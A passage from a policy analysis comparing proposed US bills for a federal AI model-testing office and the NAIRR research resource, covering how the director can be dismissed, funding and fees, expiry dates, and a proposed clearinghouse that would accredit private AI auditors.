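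The bills differ on the office's relationship with the White House. H.R. 9363 and the combined draft would give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This could have helped in the disputes over Mythos and Fable, when the office's evaluations had little influence. S. 3952 would limit access to a developer's confidential material to the developer and the office. If staff are reporting informally to the White House, as AP's sources said, that clause would at least keep them from sharing this material.

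None of the three texts would require the office to arrange model access for outside researchers. H.R. 9363 would let organizations that can evaluate advanced models sign agreements with the office, as METR and RAND already have, and would require the director to try to consult academics and nonprofits. A researcher who wanted to test an unreleased model would still depend on the developer for access.

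The NAIRR bills serve researchers more directly. Both open NAIRR to researchers, educators and students at American universities and nonprofits, require a free tier, and make supporting research NAIRR's primary purpose, so an administration could not lawfully turn it into a paid service for companies. But neither bill prevents NSF from favouring some subjects when it chooses projects.

### Who could dismiss the director

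Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would have three months from the day the bill becomes law to appoint a director with suitable experience. That deadline would not apply to later vacancies. The bill does not set a fixed term, require Senate confirmation or list grounds for dismissal, so it would not have kept Burns in the job.

The combined draft does not require the office's head to have experience. S. 3952 does not mention a head and gives the office's work to NIST's director, whom a president can dismiss.

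For-cause protection might not hold up in court after *Slaughter*, especially in the combined draft. An official who licenses auditors and refers companies to the attorney general for prosecution uses powers much like those that led the Court to rule against the FTC's commissioners. Congress could instead require the secretary to explain a dismissal to the two committees that oversee the office. The director would still lose the job, but the reason would be on record without anyone having to ask for it by letter, as Khanna did.

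NAIRR is in a better position because outsiders run it. The House bill describes an arrangement much like the present one, in which NSF chooses a nongovernmental operator through merit-based competition. The Senate bill would put an NSF programme office in charge, led by someone NSF's director appoints, and let that office delegate operational work to outside organizations. Under both bills, NSF's director, whom the president chooses, would have the final say.

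### The $20 million that the bill does not provide

H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million a year for the testing office, twice what Congress allotted it for fiscal 2026. But an authorization provides no money, and Congress can appropriate much less. In 2026, Congress gave NSF about 49% of its authorized amount. At the same rate, the testing office would get $9.8 million, slightly less than it has now.

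Twenty million dollars is also less than the $28 million the administration requested for the office for 2027. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he expected to have a better idea of the amount once the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought the office might need more than $100 million. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, withdrew another amendment on funding and loan repayment.

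The bill lets the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice-president earns. This helps an office that competes with AI companies for staff, but 15 people is few for testing every new frontier model. Obernolte proposed removing the limit and withdrew that amendment too.

The limit of 15 could also be read as covering the office's entire staff, because it applies to personnel appointed "under this subsection", and the same subsection contains the secretary's general power to hire staff. Congress almost certainly means to limit only the specially paid experts, but an official who wanted to shrink the office could use the broader reading. One extra word in the bill would prevent this. S. 3952 would instead double NIST's existing allowance of 15 such experts, and the combined draft has no limit.

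The combined draft comes closest to protecting the office's income. Appropriated money would stay available until the office spent it, which would defeat a pocket rescission. But appropriators would probably have to repeat that provision in their own law for it to take effect.

The office could also charge fees to the auditors it licenses and to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The fees would go into a Treasury account that the office could spend from "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation". A hostile Congress would have to pass a law to stop this income, as it would to stop PCORI's.

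The draft repeats the mistake in the CFPB's law. The draft says the director "may" set fees, so a director who wanted a smaller office could set none. A fixed fee that the Treasury collected, like PCORI's, would solve this problem. The office must also set the fees through a formal rulemaking, which could easily take a year. Since the law itself would expire after three years, the office might collect fees for only two.

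The NAIRR bills don't authorize a specific amount of money. NAIRR could keep fees from its users, and under the Senate version it could spend them without a further vote. But a service with a free tier for academics will not earn much this way, so NAIRR would still depend on NSF's budget and on donated resources.

### Closure, reorganisation and expiry

All three texts for the testing office would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing it by order while the law was in force. H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 also place it inside NIST, so moving it elsewhere would normally take another law. Under H.R. 9363, the secretary may study moving the office to another part of the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency, and send any such study to Congress. The combined draft does not specify where in the department the office belongs, so a secretary could move it within the department.

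The law could not guarantee that an institution would do much. A secretary could keep a small office with a director and a few staff, and say that it was carrying out its duties as well as its budget allowed.

H.R. 9363 would expire five years after becoming law. If the president signed it in January 2027, it would expire in January 2032, three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. The combined draft would expire in January 2030, a year after the next president takes office. The office could stay open after either date, because it has operated without a statute since 2023. But it would lose the duties listed in the law and become as easy to abolish as it is today. Opponents would only have to block a renewal to bring this about.

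The Senate bill for NAIRR is stronger than the House bill in an important respect, because it orders NSF's director to establish NAIRR within a year. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) requires this only if the director finds that the pilot was a success, and it sets no deadline for that decision. A director who disliked NAIRR could therefore avoid establishing it by never making the finding.

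### A clearinghouse for private auditors

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a different approach, in which the government would oversee testers but not do the testing. A new federal body, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, would accredit private auditing firms that met minimum standards. AI companies that chose to join would pay fees to support the audits. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to companies, because developers now choose their own assessors and have reason to prefer lenient ones.

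The proposal responds partly to *Slaughter*. It predicts that presidents will have more influence over agencies from now on, so it would place the technical work outside government. A president could not dismiss an auditing firm's staff, and closing one firm would not end the audits. The fees could free the system from yearly budget votes, provided the law let the clearinghouse spend them directly.

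However, a new government could replace the clearinghouse's leaders, who could then withdraw accreditation from a critical auditor or assign that auditor only minor work. Published criteria and random assignment among qualified firms would make this harder to do quietly.

The fees are the other weak point, because a company that disliked an audit could leave an opt-in scheme and stop paying. Losing one large developer might do as much damage as a budget cut. The compulsory fees in the combined draft avoid that problem but would be harder to get through Congress, since the companies that would have to pay can afford a lot of lobbying.

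### Whether to ask for more

The best argument for a modest bill is that a stronger one may not pass. H.R. 9363 won every vote in committee partly because it leaves out the hard questions. The office would have no power to regulate, testing would be voluntary, and no government could regulate a company using information that the company gave the office. The combined draft, by contrast, made the office's future depend on a fight over state laws that had little to do with testing models. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin supported more funding but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". The president would also have to sign the bill, and would be less likely to sign one that limited his control of the office.

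If Lewis's results still hold, even a modest founding statute is worth having as a start. It would give the office a legal identity that appropriators could fund and later Congresses could amend.

Supporters of stronger protection can reply that H.R. 9363 deals with the wrong threat, since officials could still drop a director or stop the office's reports. The bill could even make it slightly easier to justify withholding an evaluation. No law currently covers whether the office should publish its evaluations, but under the bill an official could cite a clause that makes publication optional. Congress might also consider the matter settled and not return to it until the law was about to expire.

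The unanimous vote is weak evidence about what else could pass, because the committee never voted on the larger budget or the higher staff limit. Some improvements would cost almost nothing. Congress could require the office to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, or to give the two oversight committees a written reason for withholding it. This requirement should be much easier to defend than a protected director or a guaranteed income, because it would still let the office keep real secrets and would not limit the president's power over personnel.

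The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in January anyway, in a Congress where Democrats control the Senate. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has already published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She could add a publication requirement to the testing office's bill in return for letting it through her committee. If she also insisted on new rules for developers, the bill could stall over the same arguments as the combined draft.
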